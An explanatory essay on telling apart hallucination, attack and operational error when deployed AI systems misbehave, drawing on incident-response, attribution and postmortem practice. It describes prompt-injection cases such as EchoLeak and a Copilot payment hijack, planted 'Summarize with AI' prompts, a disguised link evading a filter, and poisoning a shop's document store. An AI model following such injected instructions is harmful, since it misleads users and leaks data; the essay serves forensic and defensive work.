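# Telling hallucination, attack and operational error apart when a deployed AI system misbehaves

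## Why is it hard to tell why an AI system misbehaved?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The possible causes fall into three groups. A model failure is harmful behaviour that comes from the trained model itself, without an attack or a fault in the surrounding systems. The best-known kind is hallucination, in which the model states something false or invented as if it were fact. An attack is deliberate interference with the model, its inputs, its data or its infrastructure. An operational error is a fault in serving, configuration, permissions or deployment, caused by people or by software other than the model.

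Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement-fare policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the software-security organisation OWASP, classes the case as a hallucination with no attacker involved. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Microsoft fixed the flaw, named EchoLeak, before any customer lost data. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces this to a change in Grok's standing instructions. The fault was therefore in the configuration,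 whatever the person who made the change intended.

The remedy depends on whether the cause was a hallucination, an attack or an operational error. A company that blames the model for something an intruder did will adjust the model while the intruder still has access to the system.

### The path of a request

Users of a deployed system rarely interact with the model alone. Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's support chat. The code around the model, called the scaffolding, puts a system prompt before the question. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from the company that deploys the model. The scaffolding then searches the shop's help pages for matching passages and adds those too. Everything the model receives for one response is called its context.

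The service routes the request to one of many servers that run copies of the model. The model generates the reply one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word). At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model can also produce a tool call, a structured request to look up an order or issue a refund. The scaffolding carries out the call and feeds the result back into the context. A model that takes actions this way, often many in a row, is called an agent. Filters, often models themselves, check the inputs and outputs.

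Each of the three families can strike at every step:

| Step | Model failure | Attack | Operational error |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | Model misreads a vague question | A link fills the chat box with hidden instructions | Chat window cuts off the end of a long message |
| System prompt | Model lets a customer's wish override the shop's rule | Intruder with a stolen password rewrites the prompt | Employee publishes an untested draft |
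| Retrieved documents | Model misquotes the correct page | Outsider plants a false page | Update job restores last year's page |
| Routing | Routing model sends a hard question to a weak model | Intruder replaces the model file on one server | Traffic goes to a server with a wrong setting |
| Generation | Model invents a number | A trigger phrase sets off behaviour that an attacker trained into the model | Faulty serving software distorts the token probabilities |
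| Tool calls | Agent refunds the wrong amount | A tool's description contains hidden instructions | A rate limit blocks the order lookup |
| Filters | Filter model passes a harmful reply | Attacker disguises a link so that the filter misses it | A new release switches the filter off |

Some of these cases are real. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which load a prompt meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These were businesses looking for an advantage, so "attack" has to be understood broadly to include them. The disguised link was part of EchoLeak, where an unusual way of writing links got past Copilot's safeguard. The rate limit example comes from Ezell and colleagues. In it, a support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history gives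 generic advice whenever the lookup service refuses the call, so to the customer it just seems to have become less helpful.

### One wrong bank account

An online shop sometimes refunds a customer too much, and the customer asks the support assistant which bank account to return the extra money to. One week the assistant starts giving out a wrong account.

If a shop's AI assistant gives out the wrong bank account number, its search may have found no page with the number, and the model may have made up digits in the right format, which would be a hallucination. Someone may also have slipped a notice headed "new bank details" into the folder from which the assistant draws its documents. That would be data poisoning, an attack that plants material in training data or a document store to change a system's later behaviour. Or the nightly deployment may have mistakenly published last year's help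 page, with an account that the shop has since closed, which would be an operational error.

In each case, the customer reads the same sentence ending in an account number, with nothing to show where the number came from. The model also does the same thing with the planted notice as with the old help page, correctly copying a number from a page in its context.

Fortune (2024) reported that the security researcher Michael Bargury had demonstrated the malicious version. He showed that an attacker could email a company bank details presented as a trusted partner's, and an employee who then asked Copilot for the partner's account could end up paying the attacker. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has since added a case study of this kind of hijacked payment, according to the security research group Zenity Labs.

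An agent can just as realistically get a payment wrong without being attacked. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on simulated customer service tasks, including refunds and bookings, with no attacker involved. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested. A wrong account number is therefore not in itself evidence of fraud, even if it looks like fraud.

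### Chance, lost evidence and combined causes

Asking the assistant the same question again may produce a different answer even if nothing has changed, because replies are partly random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours likely ones. At temperature 0 the server always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical replies, but often they do not. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

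He's explanation is that a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and that is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 texts identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

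The effect of rounding differences depends on how sure the model is. *Beyond Reproducibility (2026)* measured the variation at the level of single tokens and found it negligible where the probability was close to 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all change a model's answers. Models that reason at length are affected most, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Some of a model's apparent randomness therefore comes from how a company runs its servers, and outsiders often cannot find out the settings. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers (2026)* queried models from several large providers in September 2026 and had to record their default sampling settings as unknown.

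These small differences add up over a long task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

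Newer agents still give inconsistent results on the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, so on 38 tasks the same model with the same instructions fully succeeded in some runs and fell short in others. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. The researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, so results on everyday requests should vary less.

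One bad reply, even followed by a good one, reveals little about the cause of a fault. If a shop's assistant gives the wrong account in one conversation out of fifty, a single retry will nearly always look fine, whatever the cause. The rarer the fault, the more retries a tester needs. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models did noticeably worse when only the phrasing of the instructions changed, so a tester who paraphrases the customer's question is running a different test.

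Evidence of the cause may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' working memory are lost first, during a request or between requests. The context is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone has logged it. Document stores last longer but keep changing, and the provider may update or retire the model without notice. Weights and training data last longest, but they are usually held by the developer and inaccessible to whoever first noticed the harm.

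Logs can help explain a failure only if they still exist. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

In the shop, the next nightly update may well overwrite the old help page, and an attacker can easily delete the planted notice. Someone who investigates a few days later finds nothing wrong in the document store and knows that the model makes things up, so they blame hallucination by default. That bias deserves some suspicion, because hallucination is the only one of the three explanations that doesn't need a trace to support it.

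The hardest problem is that causes combine, and better logging would not change that. A prompt injection does damage only if the model follows it and the permissions allow the action. Suppose the planted notice did reach the shop's assistant. It got there because someone had given every supplier the right to add files to the folder. It worked because the model used it instead of the genuine page, which was also in the context. Without the attacker, the careless permission or the model's poor choice of source, the customer would have received the right number. *Who Broke the System (2026)* contrasts research on poisoning, which looks for a small set of harmful inputs, with complex systems, where a wrong outcome often comes from errors that compound.

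### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Aviation investigators have long traced chains of causes from an organisation's habits down to a pilot's slip. Ezell and colleagues applied this approach to AI agents in August 2025, and their framework does not start by dividing incidents into failure, attack and error.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, and cover how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use this term only to describe behaviour, and do not assume that an agent thinks as people do. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause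 of the harm, and arise from system and contextual factors.

Each of these categories spans the three families. Poisoned training data and malfunctioning scaffolding are both system factors, though the first is an attack and the second an operational error. The taxonomy's contextual factors include both malicious inputs and false, outdated or vague information, so the shop's old help page and the planted notice fall into the same category. If no page with the account existed, the invented number may have a contextual factor behind it as well as a cognitive error, in which the model drew a conclusion from too little information.

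A single attack can also fall under all three of the framework's headings, and Ezell and colleagues classify EchoLeak this way. Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input, an attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model either mistook the hidden command for a genuine one or recognised it and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which, because Microsoft had not published the records needed to find out.

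This way of sorting is more useful for someone who wants to prevent a repeat, because it points to several places where a fix would help and does not force a choice between causes that were all necessary. But it leaves out intent. To decide whether to call the police, the shop needs to know whether someone planted the page or it was just outdated.

Sorting incidents by where they occur in a system does not show what caused them. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, groups security incidents by whether they concern data, the model, deployment, infrastructure or user interaction. OWASP lists warning signs for each layer of a system, with separate lists for AI-specific compromise and ordinary computer intrusion. A model file with an unexpected checksum appears on both lists, and a botched update could produce the same mismatch without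 an intruder.

### Who can see what

How far an investigator gets also depends on what he or she can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box access** covers the model's weights and training data, and the process that produced them. The usual holder is the company that developed the model.
- **Grey-box access** covers the records of a deployment, such as logs, system prompts, document stores and tool calls, but not the model's internals. A business that runs its service on another company's model is typically in this position, and it is where most incidents first come to light.
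- **Black-box access** covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Regulators and outside response teams usually start here, and anything more requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

These are ideal types. An investigator may well have logs but no system prompt, or weights but no training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Plausible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection, a model update and a weak permission check. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm shows that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and reaches medium confidence. The regulator can confirm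 a harmful pattern but not its origin, and learns that the provider has already updated the model. The confidence levels are invented too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list "benign but harmful behavior" as a possible cause, where the model works as built and nobody attacks it, but its output still does harm.

In the refund case, the shop has grey-box access, which may be more useful than access to the model's weights. If its document store keeps an edit history, the shop can see whether an update job or a stranger's account added the page. The model's developer would learn nothing about that page from examining the weights. The customer has only a chat transcript, which is compatible with all three explanations.

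## How do software engineers and security analysts establish a cause?

People investigated failures of large computer systems long before those systems contained language models. Software engineers write postmortems, which are accounts of what happened in an incident, why it happened, and what will change. Security analysts practise attribution, which means making a reasoned judgement about what or who caused an incident and stating how confident they are in it. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether an AI system failed by itself or an outsider interfered with it needs both methods, though the two methods sometimes require opposite actions.

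### How engineers look for a cause

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have described their methods in several books. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the first, treats the search for a cause as ordinary scientific reasoning. An engineer starts from a report of what the system should have done, what it did and, if possible, how to reproduce the problem. The engineer then studies the logs, lists possible causes and tries to rule them out.

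In a serious outage, engineers get the service working as well as they can before they look for the cause, for example by sending traffic to healthy servers. While they do this, they save the logs they will need later and write down what they try and when, which helps them put together a timeline afterwards.

Recent changes are a good place to start. A working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a new configuration or a different kind of traffic. Google therefore recommends logging every release and configuration change and marking them on the graph of the error rate. Engineers can also split a chain of components in half and check what passes between the halves. In the shop whose assistant gave out a wrong bank account number, an engineer could check whether that number was already in the context that the scaffolding sent to the model, which would show that the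 model did not invent it.

A good test rules out some possible causes if it gives one result and others if it gives the opposite result. Tests can still mislead. A firewall may block a connection test from an engineer's laptop even though the server itself can connect, and switching on detailed logging can slow down a system that the engineer is examining for slowness. O'Reilly's *Put It in Action*, a checklist from a debugging manual, adds a rule to change only one thing at a time.

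Google's main worked example is an internal customer's app that had become almost ten times slower. The slowdown began on a Saturday, days after the last release, and other apps on the same infrastructure were fine. A developer noticed that one type of database query had become more frequent at the same time, and the team suspected a missing index. They dropped that theory because images had slowed down too, and those didn't come from the database. The customer had a launch the following week, so Google advised moving the app to more powerful machines while the team kept looking for the cause.

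The cause was an old bug in the app's access control, which stored a new record whenever anyone visited a particular path. An automated security scanner, probing the app for weaknesses before the launch, created thousands of these records in half an hour, and the app then checked all of them on every request. The bug had done little harm until the scan, which would have been harmless without it. If a stranger had run the same scan, it would have been an attack, but the graphs would have looked the same.

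### Postmortems without blame

Once engineers know enough about an incident, they write a postmortem. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a postmortem records the incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work. AI companies have begun to publish postmortems too.

Google's engineers write incident postmortems without blaming anyone. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, an approach Google traces to health care and aviation. The reasons are mostly practical. People who fear punishment hide what they know, and changing a system is easier than getting people to stop making mistakes.

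A chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, in Google's later workbook, gives an example. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and when part of the automated process failed, they ran it again. The second time, the list of machines to erase was empty. The software treated an empty list as "no filter" and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Other data centres took over the traffic, so users noticed little, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

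In its example of a good postmortem for the case, Google examines how one operation could reach so many machines and proposes limits, rather than blaming whoever ran the job again. When something similar happened three years later, the damage was much smaller. Google also wants postmortems published quickly and shared as widely as possible, perhaps even with customers. The good example was ready within a week of the end of the incident, while a deliberately bad one that Google prints for comparison took four months and named the people at fault.

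### Rolling back as an experiment

A rollback, which returns a system to its previous version, is both a repair and a test. If the fault then stops, the change that the engineers removed is the most likely cause, but this doesn't prove it. O'Reilly's *Carrying out incident analysis* compares the change to the scene of a crime, where the investigation begins, and warns that it may have done harm only by interacting with another system. Google's standard of proof is being able to reproduce the problem at will, which is often impossible on a live service.

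A change may have caused a fault even if rolling it back doesn't fix the fault. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which engineers rolled back a faulty change, but some services took up to an hour to recover fully because the change had triggered other bugs and misconfigurations.

A rare fault may also seem fixed because, by chance, it hasn't recurred yet. At the earlier rate of one wrong account in fifty conversations, a rollback that fixes nothing has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being followed by 50 good conversations. The shop would need about 150 good conversations in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

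The rollback may also remove more than the engineers intended. If the shop's nightly deployment rewrites the whole folder of help pages, restoring last week's version will also delete a notice that an attacker planted there yesterday. The wrong number disappears, the team blames the deployment, and the attacker can still get into the folder. To rule this out, the engineers would have to restore the code and the documents separately. They could also reinstall the suspect release in a test copy of the system and see whether the fault returns.

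### How analysts attribute an attack

Attribution involves asking whether an event was an attack before asking who did it. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes a bank customer who can't get through to her bank and learns from a newspaper days later that it was under attack. She wonders who did it and whether it even counts as an attack. When an AI system misbehaves, whether it was attacked is often the harder question.

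The standard account of how analysts work is by Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, who divide the work into three levels:

- **Tactical:** how did the intruder get in, and what did he or she do there?
- **Operational:** what was the overall design of the attack, and what sort of attacker would have the skills and resources for it?
- **Strategic:** who was responsible, and why?

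The answers generally become less certain towards the strategic level. The shop's logs may show which account uploaded the notice with the false bank details. Analysts will find it harder to establish whether the same people are doing this to other shops, and the logs contain almost no evidence of who planned it.

Analysts make progress on the harder questions by comparing cases. Attackers reuse servers, code and habits because starting afresh takes a lot of work. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. If the shared code had been a common hacking tool, it would have been very weak evidence that the same people wrote both.

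Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz drew on their experience as analysts to develop the Diamond Model, a way of recording each step of an attack (*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, 2013). Every step has four features: an adversary, a capability (the tool or technique), the infrastructure that delivers it, and a victim. The analyst fills in what is known, gives each entry a confidence value and looks for what is missing. A known feature can lead to an unknown one. For example, malware on a victim's computer may contain the address of the server that controls it, the victim's firewall logs may show other computers contacting that server, and the server's registration may reveal something about its owner.

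Caltagirone and colleagues also warn about false matches. Two unrelated attackers may use the same public tool or rent space from the same hosting company. If an analyst groups them together, the group's description becomes too broad, and more unrelated cases then match it.

The Diamond Model does little to help decide whether an attack took place, because its first axiom is that every intrusion has an adversary. Even if a botched update caused the shop's problem, an analyst could fill in three of the model's four features: the wrong page, the account that published it and the customers who lost money. The adversary would remain blank, as it usually does early in a real attack.

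Because attribution is a matter of degree, Rid and Buchanan want analysts to state their conclusions in terms of probability and be open about what they don't know. They think this makes a report more credible, although it also gives critics more to attack.

### False flags

Attackers can fake many of the clues that analysts rely on. US prosecutors noted that the control servers of five alleged Chinese military hackers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a break at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan accept such evidence as support for a theory, but point out that working hours, language settings and the foreign words programmers leave in code are all easy to fake.

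Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, is the best-known example of such a false flag. It contained a block of build data identical to one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the block did not match the rest of the program, which the attackers had built with newer tools. They concluded that someone had copied the block in to mislead investigators. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

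The best protection is evidence from several sources, including some the attacker cannot tamper with. When American investigators traced the Moonlight Maze intrusions to the Russian government in the late 1990s, they combined data from the hacked computers with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings.

Making an attack on an AI system look like an accident is easier than posing as another country's hackers. If an attacker worded a notice like an old help page and put it in the shop's folder minutes after the nightly update, it would probably pass for a mistake.

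### Where the two methods conflict

Google uses both methods, and its security book, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, explains where they differ. When an engineer's change breaks a service, a reliability engineer may reverse it straight away and investigate afterwards. A security team should normally finish investigating before making repairs, because an attacker, unlike a faulty change, may be watching and can react.

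Some measures that are sensible in an outage are therefore mistakes in an intrusion. Google's examples include changing the passwords of affected users and taking systems offline before the team knows how far the attack extends. An attacker who notices such a step may go quiet and keep a hidden way in, or destroy as much as possible before leaving. *Recovery and Aftermath* (Perry, O'Connor and colleagues), another chapter of the book, describes a recovery team that plans its work in a chat the attacker is reading. It also warns that restoring an earlier version can bring back the attacker's changes if the attacker got in before that version was saved.

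Rollback is a less reliable test when an attack is suspected. Engineers assume that their logs and backups are accurate, even if incomplete, but a security analyst has to consider that the attacker may have altered them.

Assuming good intentions causes similar trouble. A postmortem leaves names out, but attribution often depends on finding one. Rid and Buchanan describe a case in which a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from a hacker's nickname, found the man's photo albums, and used the pictures to identify a Chinese military building in Shanghai. A blameless review can also miss a dishonest employee, or an outsider using an employee's password. The shop could keep the review blameless and have someone else check whether the account's owner really made the edit.

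Software engineers and security analysts differ less about publishing their findings than they first appear to. Security teams keep an investigation secret while it is under way, but Rid and Buchanan argue for releasing more detail afterwards so that other researchers can check the findings and other organisations can protect themselves. Publication can also alert attackers. After Kaspersky published a report on a spying operation called Careto, the operators dismantled it within an hour. A company that publishes a full postmortem in the first week may be telling an attacker what it has found and what it has missed.

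Perry and colleagues accept that a team may have to act before it finishes investigating if an attacker is already stealing data or destroying systems. The shop also needs to act early because customers are sending money to the wrong account. It should stop the assistant from giving out the number at once, but copy the folder, its edit history and the logs before changing anything.

### Competing hypotheses and the refund example

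Both professions risk settling on the first plausible explanation. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects advice originally written for CIA analysts. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out an eight-step procedure for weighing alternative explanations. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses, draws up a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and judges how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help to choose between them, however striking it is. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. The table also lets others see how the analyst reached the conclusion.

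Heuer's table can hold probabilities. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, the shop puts the chance of a hallucination at 70%, an operational error at 25% and an attack at 5%. It then finds three clues:

1. The wrong answers began just after a deployment.
2. A recently edited document contains the identical wrong number.
3. The account that edited the document had no approved change on record.

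For each clue, the shop estimates how likely it would be under each cause. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the current probability of each cause by that likelihood and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 100%. For the first clue, the products are 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for hallucination, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for operational error and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for attack. Dividing each by their sum, 0.225, gives about 31%, 67% and 2%.

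| | Hallucination | Operational error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Likelihood of clue 1 (onset after deployment) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after clue 1** | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| Likelihood of clue 2 (same number in edited document) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after clue 2** | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Likelihood of clue 3 (no approved change) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
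| **Probability after clue 3** | 1% | 13% | 85% |

(The last row adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

The deployment makes an operational error look like the cause, and a team that stopped there would roll it back and close the case. The document nearly rules out hallucination, although an employee might have pasted the assistant's invented number into a help page. The edit history then makes an attack the most likely cause, even though its initial probability was only 5%.

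Multiplying the likelihoods like this is valid only if the clues are independent given the cause, meaning that once the cause is fixed, finding one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. That is doubtful here, because the second and third clues concern the same edit. If the shop's employees often correct help pages without asking for approval, an honest but mistaken edit would often lack approval too. If the third clue has a likelihood of 0.5 under both hallucination and operational error, the final probabilities are about 5% for hallucination, 37% for attack and 58% for operational error, which is once again the most likely cause.

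A careful attacker can have much the same effect. If the attacker probably used an employee's login and got the edit approved, a missing approval is weaker evidence of an attack. Changing the third clue's likelihood under attack from 0.8 to 0.1, with everything else as in the table, gives about 5%, 53% and 42%.

*Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, advises analysts to check whether different assumptions would lead to a different conclusion. The starting probabilities also affect the conclusion. If the shop had started with 1% for an attack and 74% for hallucination, the three clues would have raised the probability of an attack to only 54%.

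Rid and Buchanan distrust this kind of formality in attribution, and even think the mathematics of the Diamond Model may suggest too much precision. That is a fair criticism of the 85%, which depends on twelve guesses. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to check next. Here, the shop should find out how often its employees edit pages without approval, and ask the account's owner about the edit.

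### Is there a root cause at all?

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three causes is at work. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (2000) that complex systems always contain many small faults, and that their defences stop most of them from doing harm. An accident happens only when several faults combine, each necessary and none sufficient. Cook therefore thought it wrong to single out one fault as the root cause, and believed that doing so mostly reflects a wish to blame somebody or something. Knowing the outcome also makes earlier events look more obviously dangerous than they did at the time.

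Google's engineers largely agree in *Effective Troubleshooting*, which cites Cook and says that several factors may jointly cause a failure, as the bug and the security scan did. The planted notice also caused harm only because the folder's permissions were loose and the model chose a poor source. The 85% is the probability that somebody planted the number. It doesn't measure how much of the harm was due to the attacker rather than the shop.

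But a company can't repair everything at once. Google criticizes its bad postmortem for giving every task the same priority, so nobody could tell which to do first. The shop can rank the contributing factors by how much fixing each one would reduce the risk of a repeat, and how much work the fix would take. The folder's permissions would probably come first, since restricting them takes little work and would also stop suppliers from uploading wrong details by mistake.

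Liability requires a different ranking. The police will be most interested in whoever planted the notice, because that person acted deliberately. A court deciding who must compensate the customers may look at what the shop owed them and whether it took reasonable care. Cook's argument counts against naming a single cause, but not against ranking several, as long as the investigator says what the ranking is for. The attacker can come first for the police and last on the shop's list of repairs, because the shop has no control over the attacker.

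## When is a bad answer the fault of the servers or the settings?

A model can start giving worse answers even though its weights haven't changed, because its answers also depend on the server that runs it, the software that picks each token and the settings a product sends with the user's question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed postmortems of such faults. The one from September 2025 concerns its servers, and the one from April 2026 mainly concerns the settings and code of its programming agent, Claude Code.

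### Three server bugs in one month

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company started investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

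Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon (Trainium), Nvidia (GPUs) and Google (TPUs). Customers connect their programs to it through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

The first bug was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, a context of up to a million tokens. Users still got replies, but the replies were worse. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

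The routing was also "sticky", so the server that had wrongly handled one message would probably handle the follow-ups too. One user could therefore repeatedly get bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex it stayed below 0.0004%. A Hacker News forum commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex had never noticed any degradation, which fits these figures.

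The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third bug affected how the TPU servers chose among likely tokens. Before choosing at random, the server normally keeps only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. Sorting all the candidates across dozens of chips takes time, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find the top ones. This method should make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the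 most likely token, so the server could be unable to pick "Paris" even when the model had correctly computed that it should come next.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to some steps using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which meant that different steps could rank different tokens highest. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Without the workaround, the bug in the approximate method began to affect users.

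Engineers had trouble finding the bug because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran just before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. They isolated the bug in a piece of test code that gave the wrong result on a TPU and the right one on an ordinary processor. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

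Anthropic confirmed that the third bug had affected Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 it relied on user reports that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, though it reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's public account also changed as the investigation went on. On September 9, the company reported two bugs in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. The corrupted output, which had affected Opus 4.1 in late August, was not on that list but appeared in the postmortem eight days later.

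### Why the company's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still pass a test that scores only the final answer. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

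Chance variation in test results can hide a bug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails 5% of test questions and a new bug ruins 1% of all requests at random. Some of those requests would have failed anyway, so the bug raises the failure rate by 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the failure rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.97 points.

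The bug's effect is therefore about as large as the noise. The tester should expect 25 failures from a healthy service and about 30 from the broken one, but a healthy service will also produce 30 or more about one time in six. If the tester raises the alarm only at failure counts that a healthy service would reach less than 5% of the time, a single test will catch the bug about one time in four. Catching it four times out of five would take about 3,400 questions.

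Now suppose that the ruined 1% are the requests that go to one misconfigured pool of servers, where every request fails. Sorting the same 500 results by pool exposes the bug at once:

| | All servers | Healthy pools | Faulty pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Failure rate | 5.95% | 5% | 100% |
| Expected failures | about 30 of 500 | about 25 of 495 | 5 of 5 |

A healthy pool would fail five questions out of five about once in three million tries (0.05⁵). Real bugs usually produce less clear results. If the faulty pool handles 10% of the traffic and the bug ruins a tenth of the requests there, the pool's failure rate will be 14.5%, and about 50 of the test questions will reach it. The gap of 9.5 points is three times the standard error for 50 questions, but the tester would want to send that pool more questions before drawing a conclusion.

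This works only if someone has recorded which pool answered each question. The test questions also have to follow the same route as customers' requests, because a test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing bug. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they did have were contradictory because each bug caused different symptoms at a different rate on each platform. They also had no good way to match complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump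 to the load-balancing change. Anthropic has since promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### Identical requests, different answers

Engineers looking for a bug like this also have to allow for the harmless variation that changing batch sizes cause on healthy servers, even at temperature 0. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 because it loses the 0.1 when it rounds the huge sum, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

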